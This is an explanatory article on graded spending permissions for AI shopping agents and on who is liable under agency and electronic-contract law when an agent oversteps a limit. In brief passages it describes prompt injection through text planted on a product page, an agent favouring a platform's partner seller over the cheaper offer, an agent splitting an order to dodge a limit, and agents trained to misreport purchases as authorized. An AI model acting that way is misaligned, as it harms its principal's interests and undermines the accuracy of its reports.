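# Binary and Graded Permissions for AI Agents That Buy, Sell and Contract, and Who Answers When Permission Is Partial

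## What does it mean to give an AI agent partial authority?

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that takes actions for someone, such as sending an email, filling in a form or placing an order. The person or firm it acts for is the principal. The seller, buyer or other party it deals with is the counterparty, and the company that supplies the agent to its users is the provider. The words "principal" and "agent" come from the law of agency, which governs what happens when one person makes a deal for another, as when a shop's purchasing clerk orders stock.

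In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal assistants that live inside ChatGPT. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Few people would give such an assistant unlimited permission to buy, but one that can't buy anything is of little help with shopping. Under partial authorization, the agent may take some of the actions, or use some of the discretion, that a task may call for.

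### Capability, permission and authority

A small firm might let its agent buy office supplies from listed sellers, up to $500 an order and $2,000 a month. When people argue about what that agent can do, they may mean what it is technically able to do, what its settings allow, or what it has the legal power to commit the firm to.

An agent's capability is what its tools make possible. With a web browser and a saved card, it can buy almost anything an online shop sells, including laptops. Permission is what a system's settings or credentials let the agent do, which in this example is to buy only office supplies. Authority is the legal power to bind the principal, in this case the firm, so that it owes the seller the price.

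In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu distinguish what a system is able to do from what it has a legitimate right to do. They point out that a system can perform a task accurately and still act outside any authority it was granted. Among people, professional norms and the fear of being held accountable maintain this distinction. Software needs explicit checks, and where those are missing or patchy, a system acts up to the limit of what it can do. Bucci and Lu add that a credential may record that a system can perform a class of actions but leave out the purposes and conditions that came with the original grant.

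FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, addresses the same gap from a legal perspective in a series on commerce by AI agents. Spending limits, seller lists, product categories and timing rules translate well into software, but legal authority also depends on what the principal actually authorized, what the principal's words and conduct reasonably conveyed, and how much discretion the agent had and how it used it. These settings are evidence on some of those points.

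An agent's permissions can differ from its authority. Suppose the firm's owner tells the agent in a chat to stop ordering until January, but the settings page still shows $2,000 a month. The agent still has permission to order, though the owner has withdrawn consent. The reverse happens if the owner tells the agent to buy a $700 desk and the payment software blocks everything over $500. A seller normally sees the order but not the settings. Agency law therefore distinguishes actual authority, which rests on what the agent reasonably believes the principal has given it, from apparent authority, which rests on what the principal's conduct led the counterparty reasonably to believe.

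### Binary and graded permission

A binary permission allows or forbids a whole kind of action, such as buying. A graded permission has limits or levels. The firm's grant is graded, but it addresses only four of the at least six features of a purchase that a principal can grade.

| What a principal can grade | The firm's grant | What the grant leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $500 an order, $2,000 a month | Whether tax and delivery count toward the $500 |
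| Item | Office supplies | Whether a desk lamp or an ink subscription is an office supply |
| Seller | Listed sellers | Whether the list covers outside merchants who trade on a listed seller's site |
| Time | A monthly total | Whether to buy now or wait for a lower price |
| Discretion | Nothing | Brands, substitutes, speed of delivery |
| Need for approval | Nothing | Whether an order over $500 goes to the owner or simply fails |

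A program can check an order's amount, seller and time before it pays, and it can usually check the kind of item, though some items are hard to classify. Each check still ends in a yes or a no, so an order for $499 passes and one for $501 fails. Under a binary permission to buy, every purchase gets the same answer. The firm's grant is graded because the answer depends on the details of the order and on earlier orders. After four $500 orders use up the month's budget, a $20 box of pens fails, though it would have passed on the first day of the month.

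Discretion is harder to put into a rule. FBT Gibbons contrasts two ways of using software to buy. In one, the user picks the product, seller and price, and the software completes the checkout, which leaves little to dispute. In the other, the user sets a goal and the software turns it into a particular purchase by comparing sellers, inferring preferences the user never expressed, substituting products or changing the timing. Many ordinary designs fall between the two. A platform may let the agent choose freely among approved sellers, accept substitutes within a price band, or rank offers by a weighted mix of cost, delivery speed and customer ratings. These are sensible controls, but a ranking formula that favors speed will pick the fastest seller over the cheapest, and the user may never have said which mattered more.

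Approval can also come in degrees. An owner might want to confirm every order, only those above some amount, or only the first order from a new seller. An owner who cannot describe in advance how the agent should use its discretion can set a rule like this instead, and decide when there is a specific order to consider.

### Three disputes

Three things could go wrong with the firm's grant, and they raise different questions.

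In the first dispute, the agent places a $620 order, which is an overstep, an action outside a stated limit. This could happen because the $500 limit was in the agent's written instructions but no payment control enforced it, or because a check left out delivery and tax. The overstep is clear, so the dispute is over whether the firm must pay a seller who saw only an order that looked normal.

In the second, the agent spends $480 on substitute toner with overnight delivery. The seller is on the list, toner is an office supply, and the total is under $500 and within the month's allowance. But nobody at the firm wanted a substitute or was in a hurry. This is a misreading, an action that stays within every stated limit but is not what the principal wanted.

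An overstep is harder to tell from a misreading than the definitions suggest. If the agent splits the $620 purchase into two orders of $310, each order is within the $500 limit, but the firm has spent the same money on the same goods. Whether the owner has grounds to complain depends on why the limit was set. It may have been meant to cap the damage from any single mistake or to make sure that someone looked at every large purchase, and nobody can tell which from the amount alone.

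The third dispute involves an outsider. Someone plants text on a seller's product page, perhaps where human shoppers will not notice it, and the text steers the agent to a bad purchase, such as an overpriced case of paper that is still under $500 and from a listed seller. Security specialists call this technique prompt injection. It works because an AI model receives both the owner's instructions and the web page as text, and may follow a sentence on the page as though the owner had written it. The order breaks no limit, so to the firm it looks like a misreading. Because planted text caused the purchase, the firm might also blame whoever wrote the text and perhaps the seller whose page carried it.

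No one has stolen a password or a card in any of the three cases. This matters because merchants' fraud systems, as FBT Gibbons observes, look for stolen credentials, hijacked accounts and devices that do not match, and here the account is genuine and the card is valid. A seller facing a refund demand would normally show that the customer had logged in, that the payment went through and that the goods arrived. The buying firm could concede all of this and still object to the purchase.

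### What a recorded limit proves

The firm's $500 limit does not settle whether it authorized the disputed $480 toner order. FBT Gibbons shows why with a hypothetical case of its own, in which a user tells an agent to reorder "the usual" printer toner. That could mean the last toner the user bought, the one bought most often, the preferred brand, or whatever the employer's approved vendor stocks. The agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery so that the office does not run out. The charge lands on a corporate card, and the office manager or the accounts team reports it as unauthorized. The merchant can show a completed order and a delivered product, and the platform can show that the agent kept to its substitution rule and stayed below the spending threshold. These records do not establish whether the instruction covered a new vendor, a premium for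 speed and a decision without confirmation.

The firm in the running example answered one of these questions by listing its sellers, but the questions about the substitute and the overnight delivery remain open. FBT Gibbons makes the same point about a recorded permission to spend up to $500 on office supplies, which leaves unclear whether the agent may change brands, accept a bundled subscription or pay for a premium item when the ordinary one is out of stock.

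The $500 limit is good evidence that the firm did not permit the $620 order, but much weaker evidence that it wanted the $480 one, because setting a maximum does not mean approving every purchase below it. The record still helps the seller and the provider. A firm that set the limit without giving any instruction about substitutes has a harder case than one that forbade them, and a court might well conclude that the job of keeping an office supplied with toner includes some freedom to substitute. FBT Gibbons offers the example as an illustration, not a decided case, so it shows only that the question is open.

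Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." In her example, an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The user had authorized each payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the trip is useless. Wagman wants users' instructions to include not only price limits but also priorities and conditions, such as a requirement to ask the user before buying anything nonrefundable. Mandates, digitally signed records of what a user allows an agent to buy and pay, could hold such conditions. But she notes that a signature cannot prove that the agent understood them correctly.

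More rules, such as no substitutes or standard delivery only, would have prevented this dispute. FBT Gibbons agrees that tighter controls reduce the ambiguity, but each rule covers only a problem that someone foresaw. Bucci and Lu add that agents built on language models work out their approach to a task as they go, so nobody may know in advance which permissions the task will need. They also argue that a human delegate can seek clarification when the limits are unclear, whereas automated systems act as far as the rules permit, but this is too strong for current products. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, describes an assistant that began with access only to its own virtual computer and asked for permission to use further tools as his tasks required them. However, it was asking for access that it visibly lacked. The toner order is more difficult because the agent would have to notice that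 a purchase within every rule might still be unwelcome.

### What agents may do now

For payments, OpenAI has so far relied mainly on approval. On November 13, 2026, it released ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check. Constantin (2026) describes the steps in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token that stands in for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

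OpenAI first offered Wallet to US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan. On December 2 it extended Wallet to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan and still required users to approve purchases (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). The same day, it opened Dots to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month.

A screen like Wallet's would affect the firm's three disputes differently. An owner who looks at the total will probably stop the $620 order. The substitute toner is easier to miss on a list of items, and an owner who approved it will struggle to argue later that the agent acted alone. The planted text is the hardest to catch, because the screen shows the items and the price but not why the agent chose them.

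A Dot can reach a checkout without Wallet. Ortiz reports that Dots can now sign in to websites through ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password, and many shops keep a customer's card on file. Other controls determine what a Dot may do with this capability. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users define what Dots can do on their own, and lists custom rules and a separate check before a Dot acts.

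Users may not always have to approve every purchase. Wagman calls an agent that needs such approval "a faster checkout button, not an agent", and expects users to approve the instruction beforehand instead of each transaction. Constantin reports that OpenAI also expects users to hand purchases over entirely in time, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. When Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June 2026, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* listed spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements among the controls users would be able to set, though the companies did not yet know what the product would look like. The firm's limits of $500 an order and listed sellers only are of the same kind.

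## Does the law of agency treat authority as all or nothing?

If the small firm had given its spending limits to a human purchasing clerk, established legal rules would apply to a $620 order. Between the firm and the clerk, authority has limits and degrees, and the clerk's judgment fills some of the gaps. But in a dispute between the firm and the seller, a court usually decides only whether the order binds the firm, so the firm owes either the whole $620 or nothing.

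The usual American reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of judge-made law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it, though it is not a statute. Under its definition, agency arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent then owes a fiduciary duty to put the principal's interests first.

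### Between the firm and its clerk

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, the clerk has actual authority to place an order if, when placing it, the clerk reasonably believes from what the firm has said or done that the firm wants it placed. That authority ends once the clerk has notice that the owner has withdrawn it.

Because instructions never cover everything, Section 2.02 extends actual authority to what the instructions imply and to whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's aims, as the agent reasonably understands them. Lawyers call this implied authority. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law-school text, gives the example of someone who agrees to drive a package across the country and can therefore buy gasoline on the sender's behalf.

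Implied authority can be narrower than one might expect. In another of the casebook's examples, an agent hired to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a purchase contract, but not if the seller, an old enemy of the buyer, has slipped in a clause sending the buyer's unrelated claims against him to arbitration. The casebook also cites *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, a 2018 decision in which the court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form without authority. These limits matter for shopping agents because they accept pages of terms at many checkouts. Authority to buy toner probably covers ordinary terms of sale, but not a waiver of claims unrelated to toner.

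Section 2.02 also governs unclear instructions. If the clerk knows what the owner means by a word, that meaning applies. Otherwise the clerk must read it as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context, the facts the clerk has notice of, and the clerk's fiduciary duty to the owner. Past practice can support the clerk's reading, so a clerk who has ordered toner by overnight delivery three times without complaint can more easily defend a fourth order. Under the model rules for international contracts drafted by UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organization, authority can likewise be implied from earlier dealings between principal and agent and from the customs of a trade, among other things.

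*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), by the law professor Desai and the computer scientist Riedl, gives an example of how much discretion an agent can have. At 3 p.m. an employer hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, though UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive service, because the job was urgent, the employer had named no carrier and FedEx is a common choice. They also cite the Restatement's commentary, which says that a principal who grants wide discretion must accept reasonable choices he later regrets.

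*AI Agents and the Law* (2025), an earlier paper by Riedl and Desai, describes a similar errand in which the assistant may spend up to $100 to send a document that must arrive by 10 a.m. Choosing UPS at $95 over the postal service at $75 would likely be reasonable. Spending $150 would not be, and the assistant would have to pay the $50 over the limit.

On that reasoning, a clerk who placed the $620 order would owe the firm $120. That figure is right only if the firm wanted at least $500 worth of the goods. If it had no use for any of them, its loss might be the full price minus what it could get by reselling them.

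Whether the $480 toner order was authorized depends on the facts. A clerk could reasonably think the firm wanted a substitute overnight if the clerk had seen that the last cartridge was nearly empty and had no instruction about brands, but not if there were three months' stock in the cupboard.

### Between the firm and the seller

Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, a clerk has apparent authority only if the seller reasonably believes the clerk has authority and that belief is traceable to something the firm said or did, so the clerk's own assurances are not enough. Riedl and Desai list typical evidence, such as a title like "VP of Operations", a business card, an email signature, or a purchase order bearing the agent's name.

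American courts made the same distinction long before the Restatement. In 1846 the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine said that a principal was bound by a contract if the agent broke a private limit while doing the job he was employed to do, but not if the person dealing with the agent knew of the limit. The court gave the example of a horse dealer who was bound by his servant's guarantee that a horse was sound, even though the servant gave it against instructions.

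Whether the $620 order binds the firm therefore depends on what the firm showed the seller. The seller has a strong case if the firm opened a trade account, named the clerk as its buyer and paid earlier invoices of $700 without complaint. The seller has a weak case if the firm had written to its listed sellers that orders above $500 need the owner's signature. The size of the order also matters, because a seller who could reasonably accept a $620 order from a small office might have to ask questions about one for $6,000. These facts can make the seller's case stronger or weaker, but the order still either binds the firm or does not.

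Apparent authority can also continue after actual authority ends. Under section 3.11, it ends only when the seller can no longer reasonably believe that the clerk acts with the firm's permission, so an owner who stops the clerk's purchases until January should tell the sellers too.

One reason to hold the firm to the whole price is that someone has to bear the loss, and the firm chose the clerk. Rasmusen (2004) points out that an agent's foolish purchase often costs the principal nothing unless a court enforces the contract, whereas the third party loses if the court does not enforce it. Riedl and Desai add that sellers would stop dealing with agents if principals could keep an agent's good bargains and disown the bad ones.

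### Keeping the goods

A firm that was not bound at first can become bound by ratifying the act, which means approving it afterward so that it counts as authorized from the start. If the $620 order arrives and the owner, knowing what happened, puts the paper in the printers, the firm has probably ratified the order.

The principal cannot ratify only $500 of the purchase. Under section 4.07 of the Restatement, ratification must cover the whole of a single transaction. This is an old rule, and the treatise chapter *Parties To Contracts* says the principal "must adopt the whole or none". Otherwise the owner could keep the cheap items and return the expensive ones, holding the seller to a bargain it never made.

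Courts have differed on how much the owner must know. In *Froug, Smulian & Co. v. Outcault Advertising Company* (1914), an Arkansas court held a firm to a whole contract that its agent had no authority to make. The firm knew of the contract and had accepted some of its benefits, but did not know all the terms. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, is stricter. It requires a conscious decision to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

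An owner who delays rejecting an unauthorized purchase risks being bound by it. *The Rights And Obligations Of Principal And Agent As To Each Other*, a chapter in an older treatise, says a principal must reject such a purchase immediately after learning the facts, and that one who waits to see whether it turns a profit has accepted it. Under the UNC School of Government's *516.15 Agency*, a North Carolina jury instruction, even silence can amount to ratification. The instruction cites *IO Moonwalkers v. Banc of America Merchant Services*, in which an appeals court upheld a finding of ratification against a company that had received and reviewed the contract documents through DocuSign, an electronic signature service. A log showing that a firm's owner opened an order confirmation could similarly support a finding of ratification.

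### Contracts that are only partly unauthorized

The Restatement (Second) of Agency, published in 1958, took a middle position. Under section 164, a contract that exceeded the agent's power normally did not bind the principal, even on the terms the agent had power to agree to. There was an exception if the contract differed from the authorized one only in amount, or in including or omitting a separable part. The principal was then liable on the contract as authorized, provided the other party showed in good time that it would accept those terms.

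Section 164 applies only if the clerk lacked apparent authority, because otherwise the firm owes the full $620. How it would apply depends on what was in the order.

| The $620 order | Can it be divided? | What the firm might owe if the seller agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 62 boxes of paper at $10 each | Yes, by quantity | $500 for 50 boxes |
| Toner for $380 and paper for $240 | Yes, by item, but either item alone is within the limit | $380 or $240, and section 164 does not settle which |
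| One shredder for $620 | No | Nothing, or arguably $500 if the seller will take that price |

The paper is the easy case, although a seller who gave a bulk discount on 62 boxes may not want to sell 50 at the same price. If the firm had already spent $1,700 that month, the authorized amount would fall to $300, or 30 boxes. The shredder resembles an example in *Chambers v. Satterlee*, an old American decision, in which an agent authorized to buy a particular horse cannot bind the principal to buy half of it. So when an act is indivisible and the agent exceeds the authority given, no part of the act binds the principal.

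Other authorities are similar to section 164 but not identical. Section 2333 of the California Civil Code binds a principal to the authorized acts only where they can be "plainly separated" from the rest, and it does not mention the seller's consent. The Indian Contract Act of 1872 also separates the authorized part from the rest, but "as between" the principal and the agent. In its illustration, a shipowner tells an agent to insure a ship for 4,000 rupees. The agent insures both the ship and the cargo for that sum each, and the owner must pay the premium on the ship but not on the cargo. *Form And Execution Of An Agent's Power*, part of an older treatise, gives sellers less protection. An agent who mistakenly orders more than the principal directed does not bind the principal, though a trifling variation makes no difference. An order of $501 might count as trifling, but one 24 percent over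 the limit surely does not.

The American Law Institute no longer supports section 164. Its catalog entry for the *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) describes the second Restatement as "completely superseded". A lawyer could still cite section 164 as persuasive authority, and the California statute as law in that state.

### Suing the clerk

If the contract doesn't bind the firm, the seller can seek compensation from the clerk. Under section 6.10 of the third Restatement, a person who makes a contract for someone else impliedly promises that he has the power to do so. If he lacks that power, he must compensate the other party, unless the principal ratifies the contract, the other party knew he had no authority, or he warned that he was making no such promise. Riedl and Desai note that this rule saves sellers from checking every agent's authority and gives agents a reason to stay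 within it.

Guam's statute on the measure of damages is the Guam Code Annotated's *Breach Warranty of Authority*. The seller gets what it could have recovered and collected from the principal, plus the reasonable cost of suing the principal in good faith. If the firm was insolvent and could have paid only $100 of the $620, the seller could have collected only $100, so the clerk owes that amount plus those legal costs.

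A human clerk who exceeds a limit may therefore owe the firm the excess if the order binds the firm, or owe the seller for the lost sale if it does not.

### Two German powers

German commercial law lets a business choose between two standard powers of representation, and they treat private limits in opposite ways.

A Prokura is a broad power to act for a merchant, who must grant it personally and expressly and enter it in the commercial register. Under section 49 of the German Commercial Code, it covers every kind of transaction that running a commercial business involves. Under section 50, limits on it have no effect against outsiders. The legal guide *Authorised signatory in Germany* explains that this rule applies to limits by type of transaction, place, circumstance or time, though a business may confine the power to a branch if it registers that restriction. Schmidt (2016), in *Vertiefung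 Handels- und Gesellschaftsrecht*, gives students a case in which the holder of a Prokura buys goods and the business refuses to pay. The business must pay because its internal restrictions do not affect the seller.

The seller does not have to ask about limits, as Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1979), held under the parallel Austrian rule. In the court's view, a careless outsider is at risk only if he could have recognized that the holder was knowingly acting against the owner's interests. If the clerk held a Prokura, the firm would almost certainly owe the full $620.

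A Handlungsvollmacht, a lesser commercial authority, suits a purchasing clerk better. Under section 54 of the German Commercial Code, it covers the transactions that are normal for that kind of business, or for the part of it assigned to the clerk. It does not cover selling or mortgaging land, taking on bills of exchange, borrowing money or conducting lawsuits, unless the business specifically grants those powers. A clerk who bought a printer in installments might therefore exceed this authority if a court treated the payment plan as a loan.

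Any other limit binds an outsider only if he knew or should have known of it. According to a handout from the University of Siegen, the business must prove this, but it need only show that the outsider was slightly careless. So the firm's $500 limit would bind a seller who had received a letter about it, but not one who had no reason to suspect it.

German law has one power that is close to binary for outsiders, the Prokura, and another that can be graded, the Handlungsvollmacht. With a Prokura, sellers don't need to ask about the agent's limits. With a Handlungsvollmacht, the firm can protect itself against oversteps, but only to the extent that it makes the limits known.

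### Can software hold authority?

Software cannot hold either German power. According to another handout, the University of Siegen's *Die Prokura, §§ 48 HGB*, only natural persons (human beings) can hold a Prokura, and the handout on the Handlungsvollmacht gives the same rule for that power. American law allows companies, but not programs, to be agents. Under section 3.05 of the Restatement, "any person" may ordinarily act for another, and the definition of agency requires the agent's consent. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, concludes that a computer program cannot be an agent even when it acts as an intermediary between the people making a deal.

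*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, gives practical reasons for the same conclusion. AI systems cannot make agreements, own property or lose a license, and programming one to act dutifully does not give it a legal duty. The firm's AI agent is therefore legally closer to a tool than to a clerk. Separate from agency law, statutes on electronic contracts can make a tool's order binding on its user.

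Courts could still borrow from agency law, but some rules would transfer better than others. Apparent authority would transfer most easily because it depends on the firm's conduct and the seller's belief, rather than on what the agent is. A firm that connects an assistant to its trade account, stores a card there and pays the invoices has given the seller grounds for that belief. Ratification would be harder to apply. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* summarizes a dispute over unsolicited text messages in which the court held that a company can ratify an act only if the one who did it was acting, or claiming to act, as its agent. Read literally, this would exclude software, though an owner who knowingly keeps the goods would probably have to pay for them on some other ground. The warranty of authority would transfer worst, because an AI agent has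 no money and the seller would have no one to sue for breach of it.

Riedl and Desai see the closest fit between agency law and computer science in implied authority. Neither principals nor programmers can list in advance everything an agent should and shouldn't do. Agency law handles this through implied authority, and computer scientists handle it through value alignment, which includes training a model to act on what people want when their instructions don't cover a situation. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. An instruction to buy eggs normally implies buying them at the best price, but during a bird flu outbreak it is less clear whether the agent should pay more or buy none.

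The comparison helps describe the problem but does not supply a remedy. The assistant who overspends by $50 has to pay it back, so she has a reason to stop at $100. A program has no money to lose and, as Desai and Riedl acknowledge in their later article, does not respond to legal penalties as a person does. They therefore treat agency law as a list of harms to prevent, and look to software to prevent them. Online orders pass through programming interfaces where a seller or bank can refuse a request, and a card issuer can often reverse a mistaken charge. These controls would stop an agent from spending beyond the card's limit, but a $620 order on a card with a $10,000 limit would go through.

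Desai and Riedl observe that sellers must largely trust a human agent, such as the clerk, to be honest about the extent of her authority, whereas designers can build software that has to disclose it. If an AI agent sent the $500 limit with every order, each seller would be in the position of someone who knew of it, and under section 54 of the German code a limit on a Handlungsvollmacht counts against such a person. But a seller who learns that the firm will pay up to $500 has less reason to offer a lower price. The software would also be sending only a permission. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can establish that a system gave an AI agent technical authorization, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

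### Who the agent would be

A different objection is that a clerk answers to one employer, while several parties shape what an AI agent does. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user. Their instructions can conflict. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user asks for an item under $500, and the AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450 but buys at the higher price because the platform has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user might never notice, because the purchase is still under the limit.

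*Agents Aren't Agents* therefore proposes to treat the provider as the legal agent, fully responsible for what its software does. A company can consent, owe duties and pay damages, so this removes the most obvious obstacles. But actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed when it acted, and the provider has no belief about the firm's toner, since its staff probably never saw the order.

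### What could a model "reasonably believe"?

Desai and Riedl cite a two-part test from the Restatement's commentary. A human agent has no authority for an act if she didn't think the principal had permitted it, or if it would have been unreasonable for her to think so.

The first part is hard to apply to a model. An AI agent can write out reasons for an order, but those reasons may not be what produced it, and a provider could train the agent to describe every purchase as authorized. A court would do better to skip to the second part, which does not depend on what the model believes, and ask how a reasonable person in the agent's position, with the same instructions and information, would have understood the owner's words.

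This gives sensible answers in the firm's three disputes. Nobody who had read the $500 limit could think it covered a $620 order. Authority to buy the substitute toner would depend on the stock, past orders and anything the owner had said about brands. A sensible clerk would not mistake text planted on a product page for an instruction from her employer, so a purchase based on that text would fall outside actual authority even though it broke no stated limit. An innocent seller might still be able to rely on apparent authority.

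The agent's "position" is hard to define. A clerk has notice of the emails she has read, but an AI agent may have access to the whole mailbox, including a two-year-old message in which the owner complained about off-brand toner. If notice extends to everything the software could have looked up, very few misreadings would count as reasonable. If it extends only to what the software retrieved, an agent that searches less has notice of less, and more of its mistakes would count as authorized.

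## When does a contract made by software bind the person using it?

Agency law starts from what an agent had authority to do, but under the law of electronic contracts a court can usually skip that step. It treats the AI agent as a tool, like a fax machine, and treats an order placed through it as the firm's own because the firm was using it. Lawyers call this attribution, a legal rule that treats an automated system's action as a particular person's.

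A firm that sets software to buy supplies can't escape an order by arguing that the software had no authority to place it, just as someone who signs a contract with a pen can't object that the pen had no authority. The firm may have other defenses, such as that the seller knew the order was a mistake. A dispute over a $620 order then depends more on what the seller knew than on what the firm permitted.

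### The agent as a tool

Germany has no statute on whether an AI system can make a binding offer. Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, reports that most German legal writers treat the system as its user's tool. If an order placed by the system looks to the seller like a binding statement by the buyer, the buyer must honor it. The buyer need not have had that particular order in mind, because putting the system into service shows a general intention to make contracts through it.

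The general intention is the weak point in this argument. An owner who gives an agent a list of sellers and a $500 limit has shown an intention to buy within those limits, not to buy anything the software might choose. A better reason for holding the firm to the order is that the firm chose and set up the software, while the seller saw only the order. In the guide to its model law on automated contracts, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) relies on this reason, starting from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces.

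Not everyone who regards the agent as a tool accepts that result. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* describes an AI agent as a technical means of expressing someone's will, but argues that the user is bound only under a mandate enforceable against third parties, which makes the agent's authority relevant again. The website must also follow the proper steps, including giving a chance to review and correct the order. The article suggests that a European digital identity wallet could carry an official statement that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person. A seller who received that statement could hardly complain about the limit, but one who received nothing would have no way of knowing whether a mandate existed.

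The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, has given legal capacity to trading technology itself. But Kern adds that the business owner remains accountable for what the technology does, so a seller there would still seek payment from the firm.

### The American statute

The main American rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) reports that 49 states have adopted it. The exception is New York, which has its own law. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to records without review by an individual. Despite the name, the official comments describe it as a tool of the person using it. The drafters foresaw that programs might act autonomously rather than just automatically, and left courts to adapt the definition.

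Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. It also allows a contract between an electronic agent and a person. The section removes the objection that no human took part, but to bind someone, a seller must still show whose order it was. *Anumati* (2026), a paper on how AI agents accept terms of service, treats these two steps as one when it reads the section as binding the human principal even without the principal's awareness.

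Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments count the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. A seller can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure such as a password worked. If a thief used a stolen password, the firm can argue that the order was not its act. Even when the order is the firm's, its legal effect depends on the context, any agreement between the parties and other law, so the firm can still argue mistake.

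*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes a verifiable chain of authority from the user to the agent. The chain would serve as a digital version of an agreed security procedure and help a seller prove that the firm's agent placed the order. If it also showed the $500 limit, it would help the firm prove that the seller knew about the limit.

Section 10 deals with errors, but mostly not the kind an AI agent makes. One rule covers changes or errors in transmission, such as an order for 10 boxes that arrives as 100. If the firm and the seller agreed that the seller would send each order back for confirmation, and the seller skipped a confirmation that would have caught the error, the firm can avoid the order. Another rule protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with the other side's software, such as an owner who types 62 instead of 6 at an automated checkout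 that offers no chance to correct it. To be protected, the owner must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. Sellers can't remove this protection by contract.

Neither rule covers an AI agent that picks the wrong toner, because the order arrives exactly as the agent sent it and no individual made the mistake. The firm would have to rely on the general law of mistake. In most American states, a buyer who alone was mistaken can cancel only if the mistake was about something basic, had a serious effect on the deal, and was not a risk the buyer had taken on. The buyer must also show that the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

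### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, including "non-deterministic" systems, whose output the user cannot fully predict. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the system did. Australia already has a similar rule for contracts made by automated message systems in section 15C of its Electronic Transactions Act, which Blycha and colleagues cite.

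Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an action by the system to a person, that procedure applies. They might put it in a contract covering all their future orders, or accept it as a rule of an online marketplace, such as one that attributes every order from a logged-in account to the account holder. If they haven't agreed on a procedure, Article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

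UNCITRAL wants courts to find the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not know about each operation, and a court need not ask what the person was thinking. For the office supplies, that person is almost certainly the firm. Running the system does not make the provider the buyer. The Model Law leaves any claim the firm has against the provider to other law.

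It also leaves agency law in place. If a purchasing clerk operates the AI agent, a court might first attribute the order to the clerk as the person using the tool, then ask under agency law whether the clerk bound the firm.

An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution under Article 7. If a firm's agent ignores a spending limit, the order is still attributed to the firm, even if the firm proves that the agent had never done so before. To avoid being bound, the firm would need a defense from contract law, such as mistake, or from Article 8 where a country has chosen to include it.

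Article 8 is optional because some negotiators thought existing law was adequate and feared that a special rule would interfere with it. When an automated system takes an action that its user could not reasonably have expected, the article stops the other party from relying on that action if they knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. The article covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and surprising results from a system that works as designed. The parties can agree to a different rule.

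A limit the seller could not see therefore gives the firm little protection under Article 8. The firm would satisfy the first condition more easily if it had set a payment control that failed than if it had only typed "spend no more than $500" into a chat. A provider's warning that the agent sometimes ignores instructions might count against the firm, though UNCITRAL accepts that users may not readily understand such technical information. Whatever the firm could have expected, it must also prove what the seller knew or should have known. The test is similar to the German rule for a Handlungsvollmacht, under which a private limit affects only those who knew or should have known of it.

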